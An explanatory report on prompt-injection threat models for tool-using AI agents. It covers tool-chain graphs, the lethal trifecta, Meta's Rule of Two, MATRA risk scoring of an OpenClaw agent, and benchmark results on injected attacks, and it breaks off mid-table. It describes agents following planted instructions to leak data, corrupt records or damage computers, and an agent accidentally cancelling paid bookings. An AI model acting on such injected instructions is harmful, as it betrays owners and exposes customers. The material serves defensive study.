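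For simplicity, this example assumes that the owner wrote every file in the folder and that the attacker can only send an email. There are then seven edges between the tools. The mail reader has edges to the other three tools, because an email can supply a search term, a recipient's address or a link. File search has edges to document sharing, which needs a document's location, and to the browser, which can send a file's contents. The browser has edges to file search and document sharing, because a web page can also supply a search term or a recipient's address.

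If the agent uses each tool at most once, seven paths lead from the stranger's email to a harmful effect:

1. **Mail reader → browser.** The agent puts private correspondence into a web address and opens it.
2. **Mail reader → document sharing.** The agent takes a document link from a colleague's email and shares that document with the stranger.
3. **Mail reader → file search → document sharing.** The agent finds the tenants' bank details and shares the file.
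4. **Mail reader → file search → browser.** The agent finds the bank details and enters them in a form on the stranger's website.
5. **Mail reader → browser → document sharing.** The email links to a page that tells the agent whom to share a colleague's document with.
6. **Mail reader → browser → file search → document sharing.** The page also tells the agent which file to look for.
7. **Mail reader → file search → browser → document sharing.** The agent enters the bank details on a page, which then tells it to share the whole file.

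Document sharing is the most obvious way for data to leave, so the owner might remove it. Two paths remain:

1. **Mail reader → browser.**
2. **Mail reader → file search → browser.**

The stranger can still get the bank details. Removing the browser instead also leaves two paths, both of which end in document sharing. Removing file search leaves three, and protects the folder only from a stranger who has no link to a document in it. The owner has to remove both document sharing and the browser to eliminate every path. The agent can then still summarise the mail and look things up, which may be enough for the morning's work.

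By the same count, an agent with the other three tools has two paths to harm, and approving the browser raises the total to seven. The browser's approval screen would not show the owner this increase.

As with any threat model, these lists leave open how often a model would follow the stranger's instructions.

### Why exhaustive review fails

A reviewer can check four tools by hand. Jung and colleagues used a simulated set of 30 services and 914 tools, which allows 914⁵, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁴, ordered sequences of five calls. A reviewer checking one sequence per second would need about 20 million years. Even an agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million such sequences.

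The graph rules out most tool sequences but still leaves too many to test them all. Jung and colleagues found 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of the possible connections between two different tools. If every tool had the average number of outgoing edges, the graph would still contain about a billion five-tool sequences. Their software therefore samples candidate chains by picking a tool that could cause a given harm and walking backwards along randomly chosen edges. It then tries each chain on an agent. This uncovered harmful chains in tests on four leading models, but sampling can't establish that none are left. A language model also decides which edges exist, and if it misses one, the search can't find any chain that uses that edge.

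*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a series of individually acceptable actions can cross a cumulative limit. The letting agency might allow its agent to refund up to £100 without asking. Thirty such refunds in a week would use the same tool and the same edge as one, so the harm would not appear as a new path.

An alternative to reviewing sequences is to write a manifest for each tool that states what the tool may read and where its output may go. Software then enforces the manifests along the whole chain. The reviewer makes far fewer decisions, but one wrong decision can open an attack path even if the others are correct. If a set of tools depends on M independent decisions, each with probability p of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^M.

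In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, Karunanithi (2026) ran this calculation through two enforcement systems. In artificial tool catalogs where 8% of the policies for confidential sources were wrong, the manifests blocked about 92% of attacks regardless of catalog size. The share of catalogs with at least one open path rose from 22% with 10 tools (three of them confidential sources) to 99% with 200 tools (60 of them confidential sources). To keep that share at 5% in the 200-tool catalogs, fewer than one policy in a thousand could be wrong.

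Real mistakes aren't independent. When Karunanithi had 15 language models write manifests, a model that was too permissive about one source tended to be too permissive about others. With errors clustered like this, a 200-tool catalog behaved as though it depended on about five independent decisions, and 35% of catalogs had an open path. Those vulnerable catalogs, however, had an average of almost 14 exposed sources, compared with about five when errors were independent. On 114 real tools, the models' manifests blocked 89% of attacks but left an open path in nine of 15 catalogs. Attackers still have to find an open path and get the agent to follow it before they can steal anything. But an owner can't tell much about whether their own set of tools is safe from a supplier's claim to block 92% of attacks.

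### The lethal trifecta

A short rule about combinations avoids the need to list sequences. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", defines the third capability, sending data out, broadly enough to include loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click. The warning is mainly for people who combine tools from different suppliers, because a supplier can close a leak in its own product but can't protect users from combinations they put together themselves. A single connector can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone might have written, read private code, and create pull requests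 (proposed code changes) that exposed that code.

Few tools give an attacker everything an attack needs. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools from MCP servers and confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7%, had at least one capability that an attacker could exploit in a three-stage attack. Most of these covered a single stage, and only two covered all three. A search for tools that are dangerous on their own would therefore have missed nearly all the possible chains.

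At the letting agency, the mail reader gives the agent access to private data and exposes it to untrusted content. The browser adds more untrusted content and a way to send data out, so these two tools alone complete the trifecta. File search also gives access to private data. Document sharing is another way to send data out, but it should also count as access to private data, because it can expose a document that the agent has never read.

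Four of the six possible pairs of tools have all three parts of the trifecta, so an owner who approves tools one at a time can complete it with the second approval. The other two pairs each lack one part. The mail reader and file search cannot send data out, and file search and document sharing bring in no untrusted content, provided the owner wrote every file. Removing document sharing leaves the trifecta intact because the browser is still there, which matches the result from the graph.

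Software can apply the rule automatically. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter, set in a fictional company, that never lets an agent both read the database and send external email or make web requests. If an agent would otherwise get both kinds of access, the filter removes the external permission. The full trifecta is better evidence that theft is possible than that it is likely, because the model still has to follow the attacker's instructions, and Willison notes that the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next. The paper therefore goes too far in calling an agent with the full trifecta "unconditionally exploitable".

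### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, extends the trifecta to harms other than data theft. It also draws on a rule for programmers of Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is based. As Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, reports, that rule dates from 2019 and allows code to have no more than two of three features: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version concerns three properties of an agent:

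- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or another reliable check has to be in place.

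The letting agency's agent has all three, so the owner has to remove one. Without [A], the agent would read mail only from known senders and visit only trusted sites, so it would miss enquiries from new tenants. Without [B], it could handle a separate inbox for enquiries and use a browser with no signed-in accounts, but it couldn't answer an existing tenant's question. Without [C], it would have no browser, and the owner would approve each document before the agent shared it. Removing [C] would interfere least with a morning summary. Meta describes a similar option for its example email assistant, which could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft.

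Each choice can fail. For example, a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's email, and an owner who approves documents all day may stop reading them. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

An agent may also switch properties during a session. It could start with [A] and [C] to search the web, then lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. Meta describes the switch as one-way. The web text is still in the context, so restoring communication would complete the chain.

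### Harm without private data

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's addition of "changing state" because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that processes untrustworthy input and can change things can cause harm even without access to private or sensitive data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only where it can't affect anything important to its user's security, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

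The reply works for a payment system, because an agent that reads tenants' messages and issues refunds would have [A], [B] and [C] even if it never saw a private document. But the rule now depends on what a developer counts as sensitive. A developer might not count the letting agency's public noticeboard, since it holds no secrets, but a false announcement there of a rent increase would cause real trouble.

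Two other sources divide the problem into two parts instead of three. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an injection that causes real harm must either send private data to an unauthorized destination or trigger a capability the agent was not supposed to have. The refund agent is a counterexample if its owner deliberately allowed it to issue refunds, because a tenant who tricks it into paying out causes harm through a capability it was supposed to have.

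OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows source-sink analysis from software security. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). These correspond to the two ends of a path in the graph. The table applies the three rules to five possible agents at the letting agency.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Source and sink |
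|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader and file search | Incomplete | [A] and [B] | Source only |
| File search and document sharing, with the owner's files only | Incomplete | [B] and [C] | Sink only |
| Mail reader, file search and browser | Complete | All three | Both |
| Mail reader and a tool that edits tenants' records | Incomplete | All three | Both |
| Browser with no private data or signed-in accounts | Incomplete | [A] and [C] | Both |

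The fourth agent best shows why the trifecta is not enough, because a stranger's email could corrupt the records without any data leaving. The fifth shows the drawback of a broader rule. Source-sink analysis flags almost any agent that can browse, including many that can do little damage, so the owner still has to judge how much harm each sink could do. For a quick check of a personal agent, the Rule of Two is probably the best compromise, as long as the owner counts as sensitive anything they would mind losing or having to repair.

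Leaks can happen without an attacker, and neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two requires one. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that, while doing its job, reads a secret with one tool and includes it in an ordinary message with another. The salary summary was a leak of this kind. Removing [A] would not reliably prevent it, because the spreadsheet came from inside the company.

### Insertion and activation

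The attacker's text can also enter long before it has any effect. An add-on that drafts tenancy agreements might include a hostile instruction in one of its files. The owner installs the add-on in March, and nothing happens, because the agent reads that file only when it drafts an agreement. When the agent drafts one in June, it treats the instruction as part of the procedure and sends the tenant's documents to the add-on's author.

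Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) call the first event insertion and the second activation. Their review of attacks on agents has the same main title, *Agents of Chaos*, as the exercise by Shapira and colleagues. They divide an attack into six stages:

1. The attacker inserts malicious content somewhere, such as a web page, a memory entry or an add-on.
2. The agent comes across it through a search, an installation or a message from another agent.
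3. The agent interprets it as an instruction or as evidence.
4. The content activates and leads to an action.
5. Its influence may persist or spread.
6. Defenders detect it, contain it and recover.

Add-ons are well suited to delayed attacks because an agent expects to follow them. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of malicious skills, describes skills as "executable workflows" that shape what a model believes it should do. Memory can also delay an attack. A note that the agent saves after reading a stranger's email in one session can satisfy a precondition of a tool in another. The note connects the two sessions just as the edges in the graph connect the four tools, but an owner who checks one session at a time won't see the connection. The log for June would show the agent using an approved add-on to draft an agreement, with no stranger involved.

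This creates a gap in the Rule of Two, which applies to each session separately. One session with [A] and [C] might save a note from a web page, and the next, with [B] and [C], might load that note when it starts. Each session appears to satisfy the rule, but together they complete the attack chain. To close the gap, the owner has to treat stored notes as untrustworthy input whenever an outsider could have influenced them. For an agent such as OpenClaw, which loads memory into its main sessions by default, most working sessions would then have [A].

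### A review of 284 attacks

Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources published up to July 2026 and kept 98, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports. From these they extracted 284 distinct attacks. They counted two attacks separately only if the mechanism or route differed, not if only the wording or target model had changed. The table gives the nine combinations of insertion and activation that they highlight.

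| Where the attacker inserts content | When it activates | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | When the agent selects or calls the tool | 33 |
| External content, such as a web page | Immediately | 28 |
| Add-on | When its code runs or the agent builds it | 22 |
| Tool output | Immediately | 18 |
| Message between agents | When it passes from one agent to another | 16 |
| Prompt | Immediately | 14 |
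| Model weights or templates | When a trigger appears | 13 |
| Add-on | On installation, loading or update | 11 |
| Memory | When the agent recalls the entry | 10 |

Only three of the nine combinations activate immediately. Among the 34 attacks that poison memory or a searchable document collection, 31 activate when the agent retrieves the planted content. A test that shows an agent one hostile message and checks its next action would miss such attacks. However, some of the patterns follow partly from the definitions. For example, all 19 backdoor attacks activate on a trigger, and the category is defined by having one.

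The figures show how much people have written about each method, not how often attackers use it or how much damage it does. A new and interesting technique may appear in many papers without ever affecting an owner, while a common fraud may attract little research.

The counts also depend heavily on judgement. Two coders working independently recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the 367 different attacks they found appeared on both lists. The coders agreed on the main category for 79% of the shared attacks with complete entries. An adjudicator settled the differences, so the final total of 284 is consistent, but another team could easily reach a different number.

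In their review, Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairs in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but researchers had tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of them. Protection was strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the safeguard addressed the attack's main mechanism and left the attack little chance of success under the test conditions. The 382 untested pairs are not evidence that the safeguards work or that they fail.

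The coders disagreed more about safeguards than about attacks. They agreed only 41% of the time on which component a safeguard protects, and the published agreement figures don't cover the ratings of protection as strong, partial or limited. The exact figure of 32 is therefore less certain than the broader finding that most pairs had no direct test and few of those tested showed strong protection.

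Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 247 are meant to block an attack, 141 to detect it and 48 to limit the damage. Only 16 help to repair the system or recover afterwards, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory or replacing stolen credentials. An owner who discovers in June that an add-on has been hostile since March would need this kind of help to remove whatever it had left in the agent's memory.

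## A worked risk assessment of one agent

An owner who has found several attack paths must decide which to close first and which fixes are worth the effort. *MATRA* (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment; Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score these paths. The method adapts a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It starts from the harms the owner most wants to avoid and works backwards to the ways they could happen.

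The worked example applies the method to an OpenClaw agent in an invented but realistic business. The scores are therefore expert estimates, not results from attacks on a running agent.

### The booking platform

A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses the OpenClaw agent on a personal workstation. The developer sends the agent instructions over Telegram, such as "check the latest sign-ups" or "deploy a fix". An email plugin lets the agent read and answer customers' support messages. The agent can also run shell commands, control a browser, edit files and search its long-term memory. Its workspace contains the product's source code, deployment scripts, and a file with the credentials for the production database and outside services.

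The agent queries that database through shell commands. The website, the payment program and the reporting dashboard all use the same database, so damage to it directly affects paying customers. The agent runs without a sandbox, which is the default according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets. For each, they consider a loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone or something makes a wrong change) and availability (people can't use it when they need it). They rate the impact Low if the damage is limited and recovery is quick, Moderate if the losses are noticeable and recovery takes effort, and High if the disruption is major and recovery is slow or impossible. This produces nine impact scenarios.

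| Asset | Impact scenario | What is lost | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credentials | An attacker obtains the keys | Confidentiality | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorized messages to customers or contacts | Integrity | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | Confidentiality | High |
| Conversation history and memory | An attacker poisons the long-term memory | Integrity | Moderate |
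| Agent software | A settings change weakens the security controls | Integrity | High |
| Production database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | Availability | High |
| Production database | An attacker obtains customers' personal data and booking records | Confidentiality | High |
| Production database | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | Integrity | High |
| The platform's users | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up their credentials | Confidentiality and integrity | High |

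They then choose four threat sources that have a plausible way to cause such harm:

- **A malicious customer**, with low technical capability, who can write to the support address.
- **A competitor**, with moderate capability, who wants the customer database or source code and can use email or poisoned web pages.
- **An opportunistic outsider**, with low to moderate capability, who plants instructions on web pages that the agent may visit.
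- **An accident**, in which the agent makes a harmful mistake without any attacker.

### Attack trees

An attack tree puts a harm at the top and breaks it down into the steps that could lead to it. In the University of Toronto's *Sample attack tree* (2025), the attacker's goal is to steal a research dataset. The attacker can phish for credentials, exploit a software vulnerability or find a badly configured folder, and any of these is enough. Some branches require several steps. To get in through an outdated website plugin, for example, the attacker has to notice the old version and exploit its known flaw.

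This difference matters to a defender, who can stop an attack by blocking a single required step but has to close every alternative route.

In MATRA, each tree has four levels. The customer-data scenario looks like this:

1. **Impact scenario:** an attacker obtains customers' personal data and booking records.
2. **Objectives:** the attacker has to manipulate the model and also get the data out.
3. **Techniques:** one way to manipulate the model is indirect prompt injection.
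4. **Vectors:** one concrete route for the injection is a support email.

Analysts take attack techniques from public catalogues of threats to AI systems, then use a data-flow diagram of the agent being assessed to find the routes each technique could take. They remove a technique from the attack tree if it has no route in that agent.

### From ratings to a score

The score comes from a series of Low, Moderate and High ratings, which count as 1, 2 and 3 in the calculations below.

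1. **Capability fit** compares the attacker's capability with the skill a route requires. The fit is High if the attacker is capable enough, Moderate if they fall one level short and Low if they fall two levels short.
2. **Residual success likelihood** is the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. It is High if no control applies.
3. **The likelihood of a route** combines these two ratings through a lookup table. The table is equivalent to adding them: a total of 2 or 3 gives Low, 4 gives Moderate, and 5 or 6 gives High.
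4. **The likelihood of an objective** is that of its easiest route, because an attacker will presumably choose it.
5. **The likelihood of a scenario** is the lowest among its required objectives, because the attack fails if any of them fails.
6. **Risk** is likelihood multiplied by impact. A score of 1 is Very Low, 2 is Low, 3 or 4 is Moderate, 6 is High and 9 is Very High.

For accidents, the analyst estimates how likely the mistake is instead of assessing capability, which doesn't apply. The likelihood of that step can't exceed this estimate.

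### A customer steals other customers' data

A malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. When the agent processes the email, it follows the instructions, looks up other customers' records with a shell command and sends them out. It can do this in a single turn, so the developer has little chance to intervene.

Van hamme and colleagues score this scenario with three sets of controls. The default has no sandbox. The second puts shell commands in a container with no network access. The third keeps the container, restricts the agent's email to an allow-list of recipients, and cleans output by removing or rewriting web addresses that contain encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram.

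| | Default | Container | Container, allow-list and output cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulating the model** | High | High | High |
| Shell command sends data to a website | High | Low | Low |
| Agent emails the data | High | High | Low |
| Telegram loads an image whose address contains the data | High | High | Low |
| Developer clicks a link that contains the data | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
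| **Getting the data out** (highest of the four routes) | High | High | Low |
| **Scenario likelihood** (lower of the two objectives) | High (3) | High (3) | Low (1) |
| **Impact** | High (3) | High (3) | High (3) |
| **Risk** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The four routes are rated by how likely they are to succeed despite the controls. Allowing for the customer's skill doesn't change the overall rating for getting the data out.

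The container blocks one route completely enough to justify a Low rating, but the score stays at 9 because the agent can still send data by email and Telegram. Those messages go through the gateway, which runs outside the container. Manipulating the model stays rated High throughout because a support agent has to read what customers send.

The Telegram routes are realistic. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw with the default Telegram settings was vulnerable to data theft through link previews. When a message contains a link, the app requests the linked page to show a preview, which sends any data in the address to the site's owner without anyone clicking. In PromptArmor's test, a name and an API key reached the site's log this way. The developer can turn previews off, but while they are on, a Moderate rating for the link seems too low. Rating it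 High wouldn't change the first two scores, because email and images are already rated High.

### What the lower score assumes

The drop from 9 to 3 depends on an allow-list, which would have to include customers because the developer wants the agent to answer support email. The attacker is a customer, so the agent could still send them other people's records in an ordinary reply. Output cleaning that looks for suspicious web addresses wouldn't catch the records, and the email route would remain at High. To lower the score to 3, the developer would probably have to approve each reply or stop the agent from answering customers.

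The browser is another gap, because neither the email allow-list nor the cleaning of Telegram replies affects what it sends to a website. Van hamme and colleagues note that the browser, too, runs outside the container. Under their rule, one open route through it would put the objective back at High and the risk back at 9. OpenClaw can run the browser in a separate container, but the browser still needs a network connection to be of much use.

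OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* assesses a similar route for data to leave, the tool that fetches web pages. The developers rate the remaining risk of data theft through this tool as High because it can still contact any public address. They recommend an allow-list of addresses, which would also be sensible for the booking platform.

For the middle score, Van hamme and colleagues must also be assuming that the developer has given the container some way to reach the database. By default, OpenClaw's containers have no network access and can't see the agent's normal workspace, so a shell command in one couldn't reach a database over the network or read the file of credentials. The assumption is reasonable, since the agent needs the database for its daily work. A container with the default settings might stop this theft at an earlier step, but it would also stop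 the agent from answering questions about sign-ups.

### Two other threats to the database

An attacker can also take down the database without stealing any data. In one scenario, a competitor plants instructions in a web page that the developer asks the agent to read. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 10,000 bookings, this would produce 100 million pairs. The query uses up the database's connections and processing power, and the platform goes down for all its customers.

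The other scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the condition that the booking must be unpaid, so it cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment program tries to issue refunds, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

| | Heavy query | Mistaken update |
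|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Competitor | Accident |
| Model's part in the harm | Manipulation: High | Unexpected behaviour: Moderate |
| Effect on the database | Excessive load: High | Unauthorized change: High |
| Scenario likelihood | High (3) | Moderate (2) |
| Impact | High (3) | High (3) |
| **Default risk** | **9** | **6** |
| Control | Limits on queries | Read-only database role |
| Effect on the database, with the control | Low | Low |
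| Scenario likelihood, with the control | Low (1) | Low (1) |
| **Risk with the control** | **3** | **3** |

The limits on queries include a maximum running time, a check that rejects queries expected to use a lot of computing resources, and a cap on the number of connections. The read-only role is a database account that can look up records but not add, change or delete them.

Neither control can replace the other. The heavy query only reads data, so a read-only account could still run it. The mistaken update may take a fraction of a second, so a reasonable time limit wouldn't stop it. Even with both controls, an attacker could steal customer data with an ordinary query that reads records. A container doesn't protect against the heavy query or the mistaken update as long as the agent can reach the database.

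The mistake has a lower default score than the heavy query only because Van hamme and colleagues consider a spontaneous error less likely than a successful manipulation. If a malicious customer persuaded the agent to make the same update, that attack would score 9 under their rules. The read-only role would reduce that score to 3 as well, so it protects against both attacks and mistakes.

It also blocks the correct version of the update, which the developer wanted. Van hamme and colleagues suggest an alternative that would still allow that update. The agent prepares the change inside a transaction, which the database can undo, and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent. If the developer saw that the command was about to cancel 4,000 bookings when they expected 40, they would have a good chance of catching the mistake.

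A shell command could use the production credentials in the workspace to get around the read-only role, just as one could get around the letting agency's read-only mail connector. The developer would need to move the file containing those credentials out of the agent's reach before relying on the lower score.

### How much the ratings depend on judgement

A small change in one rating can double a score. The malicious customer has low capability, so a route that required only low skill would have a High capability fit. Even if the controls made success unlikely, the two ratings would add up to 4, which gives a Moderate likelihood and a risk of 6. The published score of 3 is possible only if every route out requires at least moderate skill. But Van hamme and colleagues also write that the attack requires no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. An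 analyst who took that to mean low skill would score the risk at 6.

The heavy query is even more sensitive. The competitor has moderate capability, so the risk falls to 3 only if the routes require high skill.

The impact ratings also involve a choice. Van hamme and colleagues give each scenario the highest impact across all threat sources, but they rate database corruption as Moderate when the only source is an accident. With that rating, the mistaken update would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only role, instead of 6 and 3.

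OpenClaw's developers disagree with Van hamme and colleagues about some risks. The developers rate the remaining risk of unauthorized messages as Medium because the gateway partly restricts outgoing messages, whereas Van hamme and colleagues rate the email route as High. The two ratings don't measure quite the same thing, but both are judgements about whether an attacker can get data out in a message. OpenClaw's own threat model isn't entirely consistent. The developers assign medium likelihood and critical impact to both credential theft by a malicious skill and the execution of unauthorized commands, yet they rate the overall risk as critical for the theft and only high for the commands.

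MATRA at least makes such disagreements easy to locate, because each rating applies to one point in a tree. A developer who thinks a route is harder than the researchers assumed can change the rating and recalculate the score. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest using results from attack tests or operating logs to improve the ratings.

The final scores are useful mainly for ranking. A fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that attacks have become a third as likely. A scenario with High impact can't score below 3, so a control that usually works can get the same score as one that almost always does.

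Van hamme and colleagues argue that limits on what an agent can do are the most effective controls. The scores alone don't favour such limits, because a defence that reduced the likelihood of manipulation to Low would bring the customer-data score down to 3, just as blocking the routes by which data can leave does. The argument depends on the premise that no current defence eliminates prompt injection, which the case study doesn't test.

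### Routes and scenarios that interact

Rating an objective by its easiest route alone can understate the risk when there are several routes. Suppose an attacker has five independent ways to get data out, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. MATRA's formula would rate the objective as if the attacker had only one of those routes. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend looking at the full set of routes alongside the score.

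The rule for required objectives can err in the other direction. If manipulating the model and getting the data out each had a 50% chance and were independent, both would succeed only 25% of the time, but the formula would still give the rating for 50%. In practice, the two are probably linked, because a model that follows an injected instruction to look up records may well follow the next one to send them. If so, the lower of the two ratings is a fair approximation.

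Interactions between scenarios are harder to capture. The table of impacts lists a weakened security setting as a separate harm, but it could also make the other harms easier to cause. MITRE describes how an attacker who had compromised an OpenClaw agent could change its configuration to turn off user confirmation, break out of its restricted environment and run shell commands directly on the host machine. The route blocked by the booking platform's container would then no longer deserve its Low rating. Poisoned memory may also make other attacks easier, and its Moderate impact rating doesn't reflect what an attacker could do with it in a later session.

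An attack tree also contains only what its builders thought to include. Van hamme and colleagues rate malicious changes to workspace files as High impact, but none of their nine scenarios covers such changes. This agent can edit the product's source code and deployment scripts, so an attacker could try to alter the platform itself without touching the database.

The method is also untested on systems with several agents, where one agent's output becomes another's input. A developer who had a separate reader agent summarize customers' mail, as OpenClaw's developers suggest, would have to add the summaries to the tree and estimate how likely a customer's instructions are to remain in them.

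## Controlled tests of attack chains

Nobody attacked the booking platform's agent, but researchers can measure some of the same risks by running agents in artificial environments, where a leaked file or a cancelled booking harms no one. Published attack success rates range from 0% to more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from what researchers counted as a success and which cases they chose.

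### Harm from ordinary requests

Jung and colleagues used their tool graph to look for harm that arises while an agent carries out a harmless request. In their October 2026 experiment, they gave four models access to the 30 simulated services, which include mail, chat, payments and healthcare. Three models could use all 914 tools, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts at most 256, so it received a selection for each scenario.

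A red-teaming agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the scenarios. For each one, it took a harm and a path from the graph that could lead to it, then picked one of 12 possible causes, such as prompt injection, tool misuse or a failure of human oversight. It used these to write a user's request and the starting state of the services. There had to be a safe way to fulfil the request, and the user could not ask for or authorise the harm.

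In one scenario, a user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The planned path takes 12 steps through payments, orders, support tickets and chat. The agent posts the customer's address, purchases and refunds in a chat channel that an outside debt-collection company can also read. No attacker is involved, and the agent is allowed to make every call.

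Each agent faced 250 scenarios in five rounds of 50. After the opening request, the software kept playing the user and adapted its messages to the agent's replies until harm occurred or the agent reached the turn limit. From the second round on, some scenarios were variations on paths that had caused harm, and others were repaired versions of paths on which the agent had got stuck. The variations led to harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for randomly sampled paths and 15.5% for repaired ones.

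Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged the complete record of each run. A scenario counted as harmful only if both judges found a material harm and a plausible cause, and agreed that all the user's requests were harmless. The table gives the share of scenarios that met this standard, with results for two earlier methods.

| Agent's model | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
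| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| **Average** | **2.7%** | **10.5%** | **19.2%** |

STAC uses a language model to combine individually harmless tool calls into a harmful chain. TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller ones and revises its prompts after each failure. X-AgentRed found more harmful scenarios than either, and its scenarios led agents to use 41.5% of the available tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. This supports the idea that a graph leads to combinations a model wouldn't produce by itself. But X-AgentRed adapted its scenarios to each agent, while all four agents received the same STAC scenarios, so tailoring may explain some of X-AgentRed's advantage. For Claude Opus 4.8, X-AgentRed and STAC differed by only four scenarios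 out of 250.

The red-teaming agent designed every scenario so that harm was possible, and it returned to paths that had already worked, so the 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 is not an estimate of how often it harms its owner in ordinary use. The follow-up messages probably raised the rates too. Both judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn in only 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the whole conversation. Some of the later harm may reflect how long the tasks took, but an owner would not send follow-up messages to search for harm. The rates are useful for comparing agents under the same pressure, and the individual scenarios show developers which combinations of tools to fix.

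### Attacks through workspace content

X-AgentRed mixes accidents with attacks, so its results are not attack success rates. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested only indirect prompt injection, in 450 cases. The cases cover nine places where hostile content can enter, including stored memory, files, skills, MCP servers and messages from other agents. They also cover five effects: disclosure of information, unauthorized access, altered data, destruction and exhausted resources. The study ran three models in three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw). The highest attack success rate was 68.4%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex. Rates varied more between models than between agent programs.

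Kuang and colleagues checked the results against independent evidence from the machine, including its record of processes and network connections, because an agent's own account can leave things out. They counted an attack as successful if it had a direct technical effect, such as the agent overwriting a settings file, whether or not a service later failed as a result. The 68.4% is therefore the rate at which hostile content produced a first harmful effect, and it doesn't measure how often an attacker could turn that effect into a larger loss.

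### From a web page to the operating system

When an agent can use a computer, text on a website can affect the machine it is working on. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests this by connecting a virtual computer to working copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to install software by following advice on the forum. The attacker can write only where an ordinary member could, such as in a comment, a direct message or a shared file.

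The attacker's text tries to make the agent damage the computer or send private files out through the website. Each of nine ordinary tasks is paired with each of 24 attack goals, and each pair has four variations, which makes 864 cases. In the main test, the agent started on the page that contained the attacker's text. Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded, so the rates are higher than those for a single run. For example, an attack with an independent 30% chance of success on each run would count as successful in 66% of cases.

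A script checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal, and GPT-4o separately judged whether the agent had tried to.

| Agent | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with a user who always approves | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with a user who stops attacks when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator, an OpenAI agent, asks the user for confirmation before critical actions and when it suspects an injection. The last two rows differ only in how the user responds, so much of Operator's low rate depends on the user paying attention.

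The gap between attempts and completed attacks was widest for data theft. GPT-4o tried to steal files in 88% of the theft cases on the forum but never succeeded. Deleting a file can take a single command, whereas theft requires the agent to find the file, extract its contents and post them somewhere. Liao and colleagues attribute the failures to limited ability, and a 0% success rate is not reassuring if the agent attempted the theft.

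### Lack of skill and resistance

Liao and colleagues then made the test more realistic by starting agents at the beginning of the task. They used 50 cases that had produced the highest success rates earlier and examined each outcome by hand. The table shows three of the Claude models they tested. They reported only 46 cases for Opus 4.5.

| What happened | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
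|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not reach the attacker's text | 15 | 2 | 0 |
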